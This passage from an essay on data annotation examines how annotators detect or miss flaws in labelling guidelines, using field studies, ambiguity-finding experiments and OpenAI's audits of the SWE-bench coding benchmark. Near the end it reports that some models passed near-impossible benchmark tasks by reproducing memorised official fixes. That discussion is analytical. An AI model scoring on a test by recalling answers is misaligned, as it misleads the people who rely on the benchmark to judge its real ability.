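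The third project, back in Sofia, was for a face-recognition model for mobile phones. Three annotators labelled the sort of pictures people keep on their phones, such as selfies, family groups and a child holding a cat. The client's instructions, which came by email, were to draw a box round each face, add five keywords to each picture, and label every face from this list:

| Attribute | Labels |
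|---|---|
| Sex | Male, female |
| Age | Baby (0–2), boy or girl (2–16), man or woman (16–65), old man or old woman (65+) |
| Ethnicity | Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino, Afroamerican |

The age bands overlapped at 2, 16 and 65. None of the seven ethnicity labels was for Middle Eastern people, so most of the firm's workers would have had no obvious label for a picture of their own family. There was also no option for a face that was hard to classify.

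Ali managed this project too, and was surprised that anyone thought it difficult. When the interviewer doubted that a photo could show whether someone was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around the person's eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" He found the project easier to manage than others because nobody had asked him about it. The other annotators also found the labels straightforward. Ali gave the adult age band as 15 to 65, although the client's email put the lower limit at 16. This is a small example of a problem that an interviewee described to Saeeda and colleagues in driving data, where instructions are incomplete or altered by the time they reach annotators.

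Miceli and colleagues print the list of labels but do not comment on the overlaps or the missing ethnicity, and they don't report asking Ali about either. The overlaps hardly matter, because no photo shows whether a child has just turned two. The interviewer raised a larger problem with the age labels, which is that a photo rarely shows whether someone is 64 or 66.

The missing ethnicity is more serious, but the annotators may have thought "Caucasian" covered it. The United States government's standard categories counted Middle Eastern people as white until 2024. If the annotators did the same, they filled a gap in the guideline without mentioning it, and the client had no way of knowing.

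### Taking the client's word for it

Miceli and colleagues use the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of "symbolic power", the authority to sort the world into categories, to explain why annotators so rarely questioned labels. Bourdieu argued that this power works best when people mistake somebody's choice for the natural order of things. The study finds two such mistakes among annotators, who regard the categories as self-evident and think it natural that the client knows best, since the client is paying, knows what the product is for, and has sometimes collected the pictures itself.

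There is good evidence that annotators defer to clients. Elisabeth said that an annotator at the Buenos Aires firm would take a question to a reviewer, who could pass it to the team leader, then to the quality department, and finally to a contact at the client's company. At both firms, people settled doubts by asking a superior more often than by discussing them with one another. This works well for finding out what the client wants, but badly for resolving a doubt about whether the client's categories make sense, because the client also decides the answer.

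It is often reasonable for annotators to defer to the guidelines, since a rule that looks wrong, like the one about clothes in mirrors, may suit the model. Annotators also had short deadlines and told the researchers that clear instructions and fewer classes made the work easier, so they had little reason to ask for an eighth ethnicity category.

It is harder to establish that annotators really saw the categories as self-evident. A person who calls a task easy may not have noticed a problem, may have thought it unimportant, or may not want to discuss it with a stranger at work. Most of the annotators in Sofia spoke limited English, the language of the interviews, and a colleague translated for some of them. The researchers acknowledge that some answers were oversimplified.

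Anna, an intern who was assessing the Sofia firm's social impact, had her own explanations. She thought the staff lacked the vocabulary to explain to refugees what was sensitive about labels for race and gender. She had never heard a refugee ask about this, and wondered whether they lacked curiosity or just didn't show it. She also suspected that clients preferred a contractor that "doesn't ask too many questions".

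### A similar list in Venezuela

Miceli and Posada's later study, *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), makes it seem less likely that annotators simply fail to see such problems. It draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews conducted between 2019 and 2021, 41 of them with workers. Some of the workers were at an Argentine firm that appears to be the one in the earlier study, since the interviewees have the same code names, so their interviews are not independent evidence. The rest worked from Venezuela on three online platforms. The researchers, both born in Latin America, found this second group through workers' own Facebook and Discord groups and interviewed them in Spanish by video call.

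One platform task required workers to label the race of people in photos as White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian or Ambiguous. The list is much like the one in Sofia, but many of the Latin American workers said it made no sense to them. An American company had written it with little regard for how people in Latin America think about race.

Gonzalo, a worker who labelled hateful posts, complained more specifically that the requester would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, and said that a Latino would not interpret it the same way. A hate-speech guideline from the same platform covered negativity towards any group with a "protected attribute", which in American law includes national origin. If Gonzalo was working under similar wording, he may have found a contradiction between the written rule and the answers the requester accepted, not just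 a difference of opinion.

Yolima, who labelled objects in pictures of homes, kept making mistakes with bathrooms. She did not know what the American categories would call a *lavadero*, a sink with a built-in washboard that is common in Latin American homes. The platform also had another name for what she called a shower. The requester would have recorded these as her errors, although the guideline used names that an annotator in Venezuela could not be expected to know.

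Several things could explain the contrast with Sofia. The workers in Venezuela spoke in their own language, to researchers they had not met through an employer, and they belonged to groups where people discussed tasks with each other. They may also have been more willing to complain in general. But the comparison gives some reason to think that the workers in Sofia stayed silent partly because of the interviews.

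Annotators deferred in both studies. Most workers at the Argentine firm told Miceli and Posada that when unsure, they would accept the requester's opinion, because the requester knew what system it was building. The Venezuelan workers generally followed rules they thought were wrong. To explain this deference, the 2020 study emphasised that labels seemed self-evident to annotators, while the later one found that instructions often did not make sense to workers, who followed them because they depended on the income.

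### Grass, gravel and other things missing from the guideline

Annotators with a technical education can sometimes go further and question whether a rule suits its purpose. For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 annotators in India between December 2020 and July 2021, along with 10 industry experts and 12 people whose work relied on labelled data. All the annotators had degrees in engineering or technology, and most labelled images for automated driving.

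One annotator had worked on a project that included labelling the grass beside roads. The client rejected the work because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction that was not in the original guideline. The annotator explained that the two could be hard to tell apart, depending on the picture and the season. He also thought the distinction was sometimes pointless, reasoning that a self-driving car keeps at least 30 centimetres away from any object it detects, so it will never reach the grass or gravel behind a fence. The people who received this feedback dismissed it as laziness.

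Anyone could read the guideline and confirm his point that the rule was missing. His argument about fences was a guess about the client's software, and it may have been wrong, since a model that has to recognise gravel needs consistent examples of it, with or without a fence. The client should have taken the missing rule seriously even if it had a good answer to the argument about fences.

The Indian annotators also knew about faults in their software. Some guidelines required attributes that the labelling tool did not offer. One tool moved boxes out of place just before it crashed. The automatic checks could not catch this, but a human checker who knew about the crashes would look out for it.

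Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) provide stronger evidence about everyday practice because they watched people label. Their lead author spent 160 hours at two annotation centres in India between June and August 2022 and talked with 30 annotators, as well as team leads and managers. The study is not wholly independent of the previous one because Ding Wang worked on both.

One team at these centres checked the bills of customers in shops without tills, where an AI system tracks what people take. In one video, an adult came in with three children, who raced between the aisles grabbing items while the adult put many back. Three or four annotators split the job, each following one child, and together they decided what the family had left with. The project's statistics treated each answer as one person's work, so they could not record this collaboration.

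Annotators regularly tilted their screens towards a neighbour to ask for an opinion. They asked whether a shopper was picking up an apple or putting it back, or whether two products were the same if their colour names differed. The first question is about what the video shows, but the second is about the labelling rule. The neighbours' answer to the second becomes an unwritten rule for their part of the room, and people a few desks away may settle it differently.

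Sometimes discussion did not help. An annotator called Teju had to decide whether two listings were for the same product, but couldn't tell whether one of them was a film or a video game. She asked her colleagues, and nobody was sure. One advised her to skip the item, because their managers would lecture them if accuracy dropped. If Teju took the advice, the client would see that she had skipped the item, but not that she and her colleagues had been unable to settle it.

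The centres had a good opportunity to collect such questions. Before a new type of task began, some annotators worked through a sample, and they were usually the first people to look at the data. But the centres ran this exercise to agree with the client on how many items an annotator should complete in an hour.

### Why frontline workers might know better

Researchers who expect annotators to know things that designers don't can draw on several older ideas, the best known of which is tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example of people picking a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to explain how.

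Wang and colleagues use the term "tacit" for working habits that the training courses in India left out. One annotator had learned to look through a whole folder of images before labelling any of them, and then to scan each image from one side to the other. This habit was unwritten, but it wasn't tacit in Polanyi's sense, because the annotator explained it to an interviewer in a few sentences. Requesters can learn unwritten knowledge like this by asking.

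Ali's judgments of age are closer to what Polanyi meant by tacit knowledge. Ali could point to the skin around someone's eyes, but he had no rule for deciding that a face was over 65. His judgments also show why tacit knowledge is weak evidence about a guideline. He felt certain of them, but Miceli and colleagues do not report that anyone checked them against people's real ages. An annotator who feels certain of his answers to an impossible task will not report the problem.

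Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the photocopier company Xerox, studied how plans differ from actual work. She filmed people trying to use a copier with a computerised help system. The system was designed for users following a set plan, and it could not interpret their actions when they departed from it. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that a plan helps people prepare but does not determine what they do. For example, a canoeist may study the rapids beforehand but still has to respond to the water.

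A guideline is a plan in this sense, and the fieldwork fits Suchman's argument well. No instruction document would have covered an adult putting back what three children had grabbed. Engineers have reached the same conclusion about their own documents. In *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), an interview study of annotation for automated driving, one interviewee said guidelines cannot be very concise and still cover every detail. Another found that trying to define unusual cases only uncovered more exceptions.

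But Suchman's argument implies only that annotators have to improvise, and they may do it so easily that they never notice a gap in the instructions. For *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing firms who collected and labelled images. They found that workers' own backgrounds influenced how they handled identity concepts, such as demographic categories and types of clothing, and that this led to social biases when the client's instructions did not address it. An annotator who fills in a missing definition with her own idea of what a Latino person looks like may believe she is following the instructions.

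Miceli and colleagues seem to disagree, arguing that clients' interpretations mostly override annotators'. The two findings are compatible if clients choose the categories and annotators decide, often unconsciously, where one category ends and the next begins. In that case, annotators can't be relied on to report vague definitions, but comparing labels from people with different backgrounds might reveal them.

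Julian Orr's study of copier technicians, *Talking about Machines* (1996), is the most encouraging precedent. Xerox gave its technicians manuals that prescribed each step of a repair, but machines broke down in ways the manuals did not cover. Orr found that technicians worked out difficult faults by talking them through. They then passed on what they had learned by telling stories over meals, and this shared knowledge was often more useful than the manual.

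Annotators share knowledge in similar ways. The Indian annotators consulted their neighbours. In Venezuela, workers warned one another about buggy tasks that would mark correct answers as mistakes. They also wrote guides in Spanish, with translated definitions, extra examples and explanations of when each label applied. The platforms' instructions were either in English, which most of these workers did not know well, or in a faulty automatic translation.

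However, an annotator usually finds out only whether somebody has accepted the label, whereas a technician finds out whether the copier works. Venezuelan guides therefore included advice on avoiding bans, and many workers' groups helped their members give the same answers as the majority, because the platforms treated the most common answer as correct. Such a guide may be an excellent record of where the instructions are confusing, but it also makes annotators agree more, so a requester who looks only at the labels will see less evidence of confusion.

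The last of these ideas is standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers, including Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding, developed from Marxist thought in the 1970s and 1980s. They argued that people at the bottom of a social hierarchy can come to understand things about it that those at the top miss, because they have to deal with their superiors' view of the world and also live with its consequences.

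Most standpoint theorists think that people have to achieve a standpoint, usually by reflecting on their situation together. They would not be surprised that there is no record of Middle Eastern refugees objecting to a list of ethnicities that left them out, though a crude reading of the theory implies that the refugees should have been the first to object. The Venezuelan workers, who belonged to groups and objected to the race labels, fit the theorists' view better than the crude one. So do the annotators in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), who judged sentences for their effect on autistic people. After discussing the task as a group, they understood one another's reasoning better and proposed a simpler set of labels. But researchers had also invited them to a session on redesigning the task, so discussion may not be the only cause.

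The more careful version is hard to refute, because annotators who object to a category are said to have achieved a standpoint, and those who say nothing are said not to have achieved it yet. A more useful version would predict that annotators who discuss a guideline find more of its flaws than similar annotators who work alone. The fieldwork cannot test this prediction, because the sites differed in too many other ways.

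### Which flaws annotators saw

Annotators most clearly noticed flaws that stopped them from finishing an item or led someone to reject their work. These included the missing rule about gravel, the attributes that were not in the tool, and the unfamiliar names for parts of a bathroom. On a Venezuelan platform, a requester who had asked workers to label adult content in images began sending videos without changing the instructions. The old rules did not fit the videos, which confused some workers, and the requester had to add new ones.

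Annotators also knew that a client could accept an inaccurate label. An annotator in India told Wang and colleagues that she tagged objects that fitted no category as "no class". She added that following the client's criteria didn't make the tag right.

Annotators rarely raised flaws that left the work easy to do. The overlapping age bands and the missing ethnicity in Sofia are the best examples, although nobody asked the annotators about them directly. An even less visible flaw was in a driving guideline that Miceli and Posada found among their documents. It had a rule for pedestrians sitting on the ground or on a bench, but at first none for people lying there, as homeless people often do. The requester later added a label for them. Miceli and Posada do not report who noticed the omission, so it is unclear whether annotators did.

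Objections that a category measured the wrong thing were rarer still, and came from people who knew something beyond the guideline. The annotator who questioned the gravel rule knew a little about how self-driving cars work, and Gonzalo knew what an insult to Latinos sounds like. There is little sign of such objections from annotators without this kind of knowledge. One guideline told workers to mark social media posts that were "building awareness", by which the requester meant awareness of brands and products, not personal matters. Miceli and Posada criticise this definition as commercial, but do not report that any worker did.

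All these studies record only the flaws that an annotator mentioned or a researcher happened to spot. Nobody knew how many flaws the guidelines contained, so the fieldwork cannot show what share annotators found.

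## Experiments that asked annotators to find the flaws

Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting flaws themselves, so that they know how many there are. For *WingIt*, Manam and Quinn (2018) wrote 34 short web-search tasks with 65 deliberate ambiguities and posted them on Mechanical Turk, where 304 people took part. One task was to find when the Harry Potter film came out, although there are eight. Another was to find a city in Texas with an average May temperature of 20 to 30, with no mention of Celsius or Fahrenheit.

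Some workers had to use the instructions as written. The rest could question or rewrite them if they also guessed what the requester had meant. They received 10 cents for a correct guess and 5 cents for a wrong one, on top of 40 cents for the task. The four groups with this option "guessed" 10, 13, 24 and 25 of the 65 ambiguities (15% to 38%).

These counts seem low for workers with a financial reason to look for flaws, but they may refer to correct guesses and not to problems noticed. Manam and Quinn also write that workers identified most of the ambiguities and then picked the wrong answer. Workers who could not ask anything got 39% of their answers right. Accuracy rose to about 63% when the requester replied within three minutes, but it hardly changed when workers had to carry on with their own guesses.

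Workers found ambiguities, and the answers improved only when the requester resolved them. Finding ambiguities therefore does not guarantee better answers. It would take a further experiment to establish that better labels produce a better model.

### Dogs, toy dogs and wolves

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) asked annotators to look for ambiguities before any labelling began, whereas Manam and Quinn's workers came across them while doing the job.

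Their method has three stages. First, annotators read the guideline and search Google Images for a picture that it leaves ambiguous. In the main test, the guideline was just the question "Is there a dog in this image?" They upload the picture with a short tag describing the problem, such as "toy dog". Second, the requester goes through the pictures and marks each one as a yes, a no or not worth including. Third, software adds the chosen examples to the guideline, and other annotators label the data with it. The requester can try the new version on a sample first and repeat the search if the labels are still poor.

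The researchers had to rewrite their own guideline for this search after early trials. Some annotators had sent more pictures of the problem shown in the example. Others had sent pictures that were ambiguous in general, like the results of searching for "ambiguous image", and had nothing to do with dogs.

After that, 15 annotators searched on their own. Nine submitted a valid example, and these covered four distinct problems, all of which the researchers considered useful. Another 15 annotators could see what earlier annotators had found. They submitted 14 valid examples covering six distinct problems, five of them useful. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that collaboration helps. It seems to have helped annotators understand what to do, but the second group found only one more useful problem than the first.

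Some of the examples that annotators found surprised the researchers. One annotator tagged a picture of a Chihuahua as "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the term covers small breeds as well as children's toys. Another sent a photo of a man, which the researchers took for spam until they recognised him as Dog the Bounty Hunter, a reality television star.

To test whether such examples improved labels, the researchers wrote three questions, each with two possible meanings, making six tasks. They compared guidelines with no examples, with random examples, and with the tags of ambiguous cases. The percentages are the share of labels that matched what the requester meant.

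| Question | What the requester meant | No examples | Random examples | Tags of ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | Real dogs, including small breeds | 76% | 83% | 91% |
| Is there a dog? | The same, plus similar animals such as wolves and foxes | 70% | 66% | 91% |
| Is there a fake dog? | Animals that people confuse with dogs | 48% | 59% | 79% |
| Is there a fake dog? | Cartoons, toys, robots, statues and other objects | 79% | 86% | 87% |
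| Is there a toy dog? | Small breeds | 69% | 79% | 91% |
| Is there a toy dog? | Children's toys | 93% | 96% | 97% |

The tags beat both alternatives in all six tasks. They also beat the pictures they came from, perhaps because a tag like "inanimate objects" covers more cases than a photo of one statue.

The gains were largest where the requester meant something unusual. Nobody could work out from "Is there a dog in this image?" that a fox counts, so answering "no" was reasonable but wrong. When the requester meant the obvious thing, as with children's toys, there was little to improve. The experiment therefore measures how well examples convey a decision that only the requester had known, and the benefit depends on how unusual that decision was.

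The size of the effect is also uncertain. Only nine annotators labelled each image under each version of the guideline, and the researchers ran no significance tests. They also acted as the requester, so they knew which kinds of image were in the test when they chose the clarifying examples.

Wolves and foxes remained a problem even with the examples. In the task where these animals counted, annotators labelled them correctly 37% of the time with no examples and 15% with random ones. Accuracy rose to 74% with tags, but was only 48% with tags and pictures together. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that annotators couldn't tell the species apart, but that can't be the whole explanation, because dogs and wolves get the same answer in this task, so confusing them causes no errors. Annotators may not have known which animals besides dogs the rule covered, in which case the new guideline was itself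 ambiguous.

New examples had mixed effects on cases they didn't mention. After annotators learned that robot dogs didn't count, they also rejected stuffed toys, and accuracy on those rose from 22% to 100%. But accuracy fell from 89% to 80% on another group of ambiguous pictures without examples, and from 100% to 91% on ordinary dogs. These falls may be due to chance, since there were few labels.

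Requesters would not have got the same improvement by hiring more annotators. In two of the tasks, annotators given the guideline with random examples were about 42% accurate on the ambiguous pictures, and the majority vote was wrong even with nine annotators, more than the three or five that most projects use.

### Starting from disagreements

A web search can turn up problems that never occur in the requester's data and miss some that do. *Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018) describes a tool that starts from the data instead. The tool has annotators label a sample under a rough guideline, then picks out the items most likely to be confusing, for instance because annotators disagreed. Other annotators decide for each of these items whether the guideline allows more than one answer. Those who think it does write a rule to add, while the others give the answer and explain it, and the requester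 can then use the item to test newcomers. The two jobs take about the same time, so annotators don't save any by pretending that a confusing item is clear.

Sprout groups the suggestions and shows the requester the most common problems first. For a task about pictures of cars, annotators proposed rules that a requester might not have thought of, such as counting a picture only if it "has the car as the main subject". Sprout discards annotators' opinions on the right label, on the grounds that only the requester can decide that.

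Sprout also detects some ambiguities that no individual annotator noticed. Sometimes several annotators said that an item was perfectly clear but gave different answers, because each had thought of only one reading. Sprout treats these items as ambiguous too. Like agreement statistics, it is less likely to reveal a misreading that everyone shares, such as the assumption that a wolf doesn't count as a dog.

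To test Sprout, Bragg and colleagues recruited 11 students to act as requesters. The students had 18 minutes to improve each of two one-line guidelines, "Is this an image of a car?" and "Is this a website about travel?" They used Sprout for one, and for the other they sorted the items without help from annotators. Most preferred Sprout, but about half said they would use both methods in future. One wanted to begin alone so that the annotators' ideas wouldn't influence her own.

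Two experts, one of them an author of the study, then rated the guidelines on a five-point scale without knowing which method had produced them. For cars, both experts rated the Sprout guidelines 1.2 points higher on average. If the methods were equally good, a gap that large would still occur about 11% of the time. For travel websites, there was no difference.

Bragg and colleagues did not measure whether better guidelines led to better labels. They had no common set of correct answers, because each student had decided individually what counted as a car. Pradhan and colleagues could measure accuracy only because they had fixed the requester's meaning in advance. Real requesters are more like the students, who had to work out what they wanted as they went along. Annotators' questions probably help requesters do this too, but the benefit is hard to measure.

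### Software and language models as critics

Manam, Thomas and Quinn (2022), in *TaskLint*, tried to find ambiguities without annotators. TaskLint is a program that checks instructions before the requester posts them, like a spelling checker. It combines 12 existing language tools to look for 19 of the 25 kinds of ambiguity on the researchers' list. For example, it prompts the requester to spell out "HCI", to give a unit for a building's height, and to say what workers should enter if a sentence contains no adjective.

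For the test, 20 people who had never designed such tasks each wrote instructions for three web searches. The researchers showed them the finished answers and asked for instructions that would lead a stranger to the same answers, so that participants couldn't copy the wording of a description. TaskLint then issued 330 warnings, and the participants judged 154 of them useful. Warnings about missing units were useful most often, in 12 of 15 cases. Warnings about place names that might be ambiguous were useful once in 12.

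The participants revised their instructions, and 439 workers on Mechanical Turk received either the old or the new versions. The odds of a correct answer were 1.58 times as high with the new versions, which would raise accuracy from, for example, 50% to 61%. Some of the improvement may have come from participants rereading their own instructions, because there was no comparison group that revised its instructions without the warnings.

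One of TaskLint's tools, the 2019 language model RoBERTa, looked for contradictions, and only 1 of its 14 warnings was useful. Today's models are so much better at interpreting text that this result doesn't indicate what they can do. A current chatbot could process a 140-page driving guideline in minutes. It would probably find the contradictory rules about armour and the overlapping age bands, and it might even flag the missing trams.

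Counting useful warnings doesn't show whether a model finds the same flaws as annotators do. A fair comparison would give both the same guideline and items, with planted flaws, and check which ones each found. The two lists would probably differ. A model that sees only the guideline can find contradictions and undefined words, but it can't detect that the labelling tool lacks an attribute the guideline requires, or that dry grass looks like gravel in some of the pictures. It may also call a confusing item clear, as some annotators did, if it settles on one plausible reading and misses the other. Neither a model nor an annotator can tell from the text that this particular requester wants foxes.

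### When a longer guideline makes no difference

A rule that settles an ambiguity is useful only if annotators follow it. *Disambiguating sentiment annotation* (Äyräväinen, Hinds and Davidson, 2025), a University of Bath study, compared two sets of instructions. Two groups of 53 people labelled 252 sentences as positive, negative, mixed or neutral. Other crowd workers had written the sentences to be hard to classify. One group received a few lines of instructions with two examples. The other received a definition of sentiment, three examples of each label and rules for nine kinds of awkward sentence. The researchers based these rules partly on difficulties that annotators had reported in earlier studies.

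Annotators who had the detailed guideline did not agree more with one another, and they were no more consistent with themselves when they labelled 72 of the sentences again a week later. Äyräväinen and colleagues had predicted that the guideline would make labels more consistent.

The researchers also asked annotators how they had chosen labels, what they had found difficult and how to improve the task. Many had used simple shortcuts despite the rules. Äyräväinen and colleagues concluded that instructions work when annotators are engaged in the task and the rules match their intuition. They saw signs that detailed rules may help with a few kinds of sentence, including rhetorical questions and sentences like "England lost to France", where the sentiment depends on which side the reader takes.

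This is very different from the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, where a detailed guideline greatly improved agreement. The Bath sentences were unusually difficult, which may explain part of the difference, but the rules may explain more. One rule says that a sentence that praises one thing and criticises another is "mixed" if the two feelings are equally strong, and otherwise takes the label of the stronger one. "I liked the food, but the waiter was rude" is therefore mixed, but it becomes negative if the waiter was *very* rude. Excellent food with slow service is positive. An annotator who follows this rule still has to weigh the food against the waiter, and people will weigh them differently.

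Neither the Bath team nor the other researchers trained a model on the labels they collected. The work on dogs and the two studies by Manam's group showed improvements in labels or answers, and Sprout's evaluation covered only the guidelines. In some cases, fixing the guidelines would surely improve the model. For example, a car that should avoid animals can't learn to avoid wolves from labels that leave them out. But if the flaw is the requester's decision, as with the rule that rewarded headings, a clearer guideline could make the model worse.

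### Ninety-three developers and a coding test

The largest exercise of this kind in AI evaluation concerned SWE-bench, a test of whether AI systems can fix problems in software. Each task comes from a problem that somebody reported, and programmers later fixed, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system receives the report and the code and writes its own fix, which must pass hidden tests taken from the programmers' work. The report is like a guideline the AI system has to follow, and the hidden tests are like the preset answers in a gold task. If the tests require something that the report leaves out, a good fix will fail.

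OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that the program ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether they were missing something. To pass the tests, a fix had to display a warning with exact wording. The project's programmers had agreed on that wording in a later discussion that the AI system couldn't see.

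OpenAI had 93 experienced Python developers screen 1,699 of these tasks. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them to test the developers, who received detailed feedback. Three developers then separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the report was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid fixes. They could also describe any other serious problem in their own words. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3, or reported another major problem.

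OpenAI's method is close to the opposite of a majority vote, and it suits the search for flaws. If each developer has an even chance of noticing a flaw, a majority of three will catch it 50% of the time, but at least one of the three will catch it 88% of the time. The method also produces more false alarms. If each developer objects to one sound task in ten, it will discard 27% of the sound tasks, compared with 3% under a majority vote.

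The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks in total and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. It admits that its filtering was probably too strict.

This is the clearest evidence of any study described here that skilled people will report many flaws when they are paid to look. However, the developers didn't have to work out what to look for, because OpenAI had already identified the two main problems and wrote a question about each. It credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the issues. The developers established how common these flaws were and which tasks had them, which is different from discovering a new kind of flaw.

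GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, solved 16% of the original test and 33.2% of the screened one. Part of the rise could come from a larger share of easy tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones.

These figures also give a rough idea of how many discarded tasks were not impossible. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 31.7% of tasks that survived, it must have solved about 8% of the others to reach 16% overall:

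0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × 8% ≈ 16%

This supports OpenAI's admission that it was too strict, although a model can also pass a flawed task by luck or by remembering the answer.

OpenAI dropped the flawed tasks instead of repairing them, although somebody could have rewritten the vague reports and unfair tests that the developers had identified. The screening produced a more accurate test, but OpenAI did not set out to show that the screening improved any model.

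### What the developers missed

Companies across the industry adopted the screened test, and by early 2026 the best score was 80.9%. Progress had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

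They found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI had deliberately chosen tasks on which a strong model struggled, so this rate can't be applied to all 500. But even if the other 362 were perfect, 16% of the screened test would be flawed, so an honest model could not be expected to score much above 84%. The best models were already close to that score.

All these tasks had passed review by three developers in 2024, and most of the flaws were of a kind the developers had been looking for. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a good fix didn't need. A task from Pylint, a tool that checks code, required a function called "get_annotation", although that name doesn't appear in the report. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't requested in the report. One report from the mathematics library SymPy described a single bug, but its tests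 came from a fix for three.

Unfair tests may be hard to notice without a second solution to compare. Someone who has just read the official fix, with its "get_annotation" function, may not realize that another programmer would have chosen a different name. By 2026, OpenAI could use 64 attempts by o3 to see where a capable system kept failing.

Researchers can also use a language model's failures to find flaws in a guideline. OpenAI's engineers used o3's failures to choose which tasks to audit, rather than asking o3 for its opinion of them, and more than half of those tasks were flawed. The audit would have missed any tests that accept bad fixes among the tasks o3 solved every time, because such tests don't make a model fail.

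OpenAI also abandoned the test because the code and the discussions around it are public, and some of the answers had been in AI models' training data. The developers could not have discovered this by reading the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter called "edit_only" that the report did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce parts of the official fixes.

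The two problems made each other worse. On a task with an unfair test, a model working only from the report would fail, while one that remembered the official fix could pass, so the flaws that the developers missed gave an advantage to models that had seen the answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. According to the website NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited that benchmark too and found serious flaws, including overly strict tests and vague descriptions, in about 30% of its 731 public tasks. The developers had screened for the same two problems in 2024.

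## How pay and quality checks reward the wrong label

OpenAI paid its developers to look for flaws, but most annotators are paid to supply labels. The requester or intermediary can withhold their pay or end the job if the labels fail a check. An annotator who notices a flaw in the guideline may therefore have to choose between the label she thinks is right and the one she thinks will pass.

Suppose an annotator is sure that the right label for an item is A, but believes there is a 70% chance that the checker's key has B, perhaps because she has failed similar items before. She is paid 50 cents only if her answer matches the key. Answering A earns her 0.3 × 50 = 15 cents on average, and answering B earns 0.7 × 50 = 35 cents. Her confidence in A doesn't affect either amount. If she chooses the answer that pays more on average, the dataset will record her guess about the key, which will look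 exactly like an honest label.

In prescriptive annotation, the requester's view defines the right label, so an annotator who has learned to predict that view is doing her job. Predicting it becomes a problem when the requester would have changed the answer key after hearing why she preferred a different label.

### Gold tasks and accuracy targets

Gold tasks, the items with an answer key, can spread this effect to items without one. Requesters often hide them among ordinary items, so annotators don't know which answers will be checked. If one item in twenty is a gold task, it is safest to apply the checker's rule to all twenty, so a bad rule can determine the labels on the other nineteen as well.

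High accuracy targets increase the penalty for departing from the answer key. *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes annotation centres in China, including one where the first author interned for nine weeks. Clients typically required accuracy above 95%, and some wanted 98% or 99%. Reviewers checked the annotators' work, quality inspectors checked it again, and then the client's staff inspected it, sometimes by running algorithms on the data. Managers enforced the targets with pay deductions, suspensions and compulsory unpaid retraining. Zimo, who had worked as both annotator and reviewer, said that "accuracy means meeting clients' requirements".

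Targets this high leave almost no room for mistakes in the answer key. On an entrance test of ten gold tasks, with two possible labels each and a pass mark of nine, someone clicking at random has a 1% chance of passing, while a careful annotator who is right 95% of the time has a 91% chance. If two of the ten answers in the key are wrong, the random clicker's chance stays the same, but the careful annotator's drops to about 7% unless she works out which wrong answers the requester expects.

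Miceli and Posada describe accuracy scores, fixed lists of labels, and platforms that don't accept workers' feedback as tools that impose requesters' views on data. The three reinforce each other. When the label an annotator needs is missing and she can't explain the problem, she has to choose from the listed labels, and she learns from her score which of them to prefer.

### Agreement and rejection

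Some projects have no answer key and instead compare annotators with one another, treating the majority's answer as correct. Each annotator then has to guess what the others will choose.

Suppose a vague rule splits annotators evenly between A and B. Two of them will agree 50% of the time, which is low enough to worry most requesters. Then word goes round that B is the safe answer. If half the annotators switch to B whatever they think, and the rest go on answering honestly, B's share rises to 75% and agreement to 0.75² + 0.25², or about 63%. Once everyone has switched, agreement is 100%. The rule is as vague as it was at the start, but the requester's main warning sign has disappeared. (If most annotators had honestly preferred A, agreement would fall at first and rise later, as B took over.)

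Rejecting work speeds this up. *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), based on nine months of fieldwork in China, describes the managers mentioned earlier who rejected large numbers of people over low agreement, without paying them. After one such rejection, an annotator has learned that a well-founded minority answer can cost her a day's wages.

Managers may want a single label for an item even when they know it is ambiguous. Several of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed did, because the systems they were building needed one answer.

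Rejections also affect future work. If a requester sets an approval threshold of 95%, as the study that paid a cent per comparison did, an annotator with 1,000 completed tasks and a 96% approval rate will fall below it after 11 more rejections in a row. A newcomer with 100 tasks and the same rate will fall below it after two. One badly written batch can therefore shut an annotator out of work from other requesters. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, many Chinese platforms often pay only after confirming that the work meets preset standards, so people can spend hours on tasks and earn nothing.

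### Time limits and the price of a report

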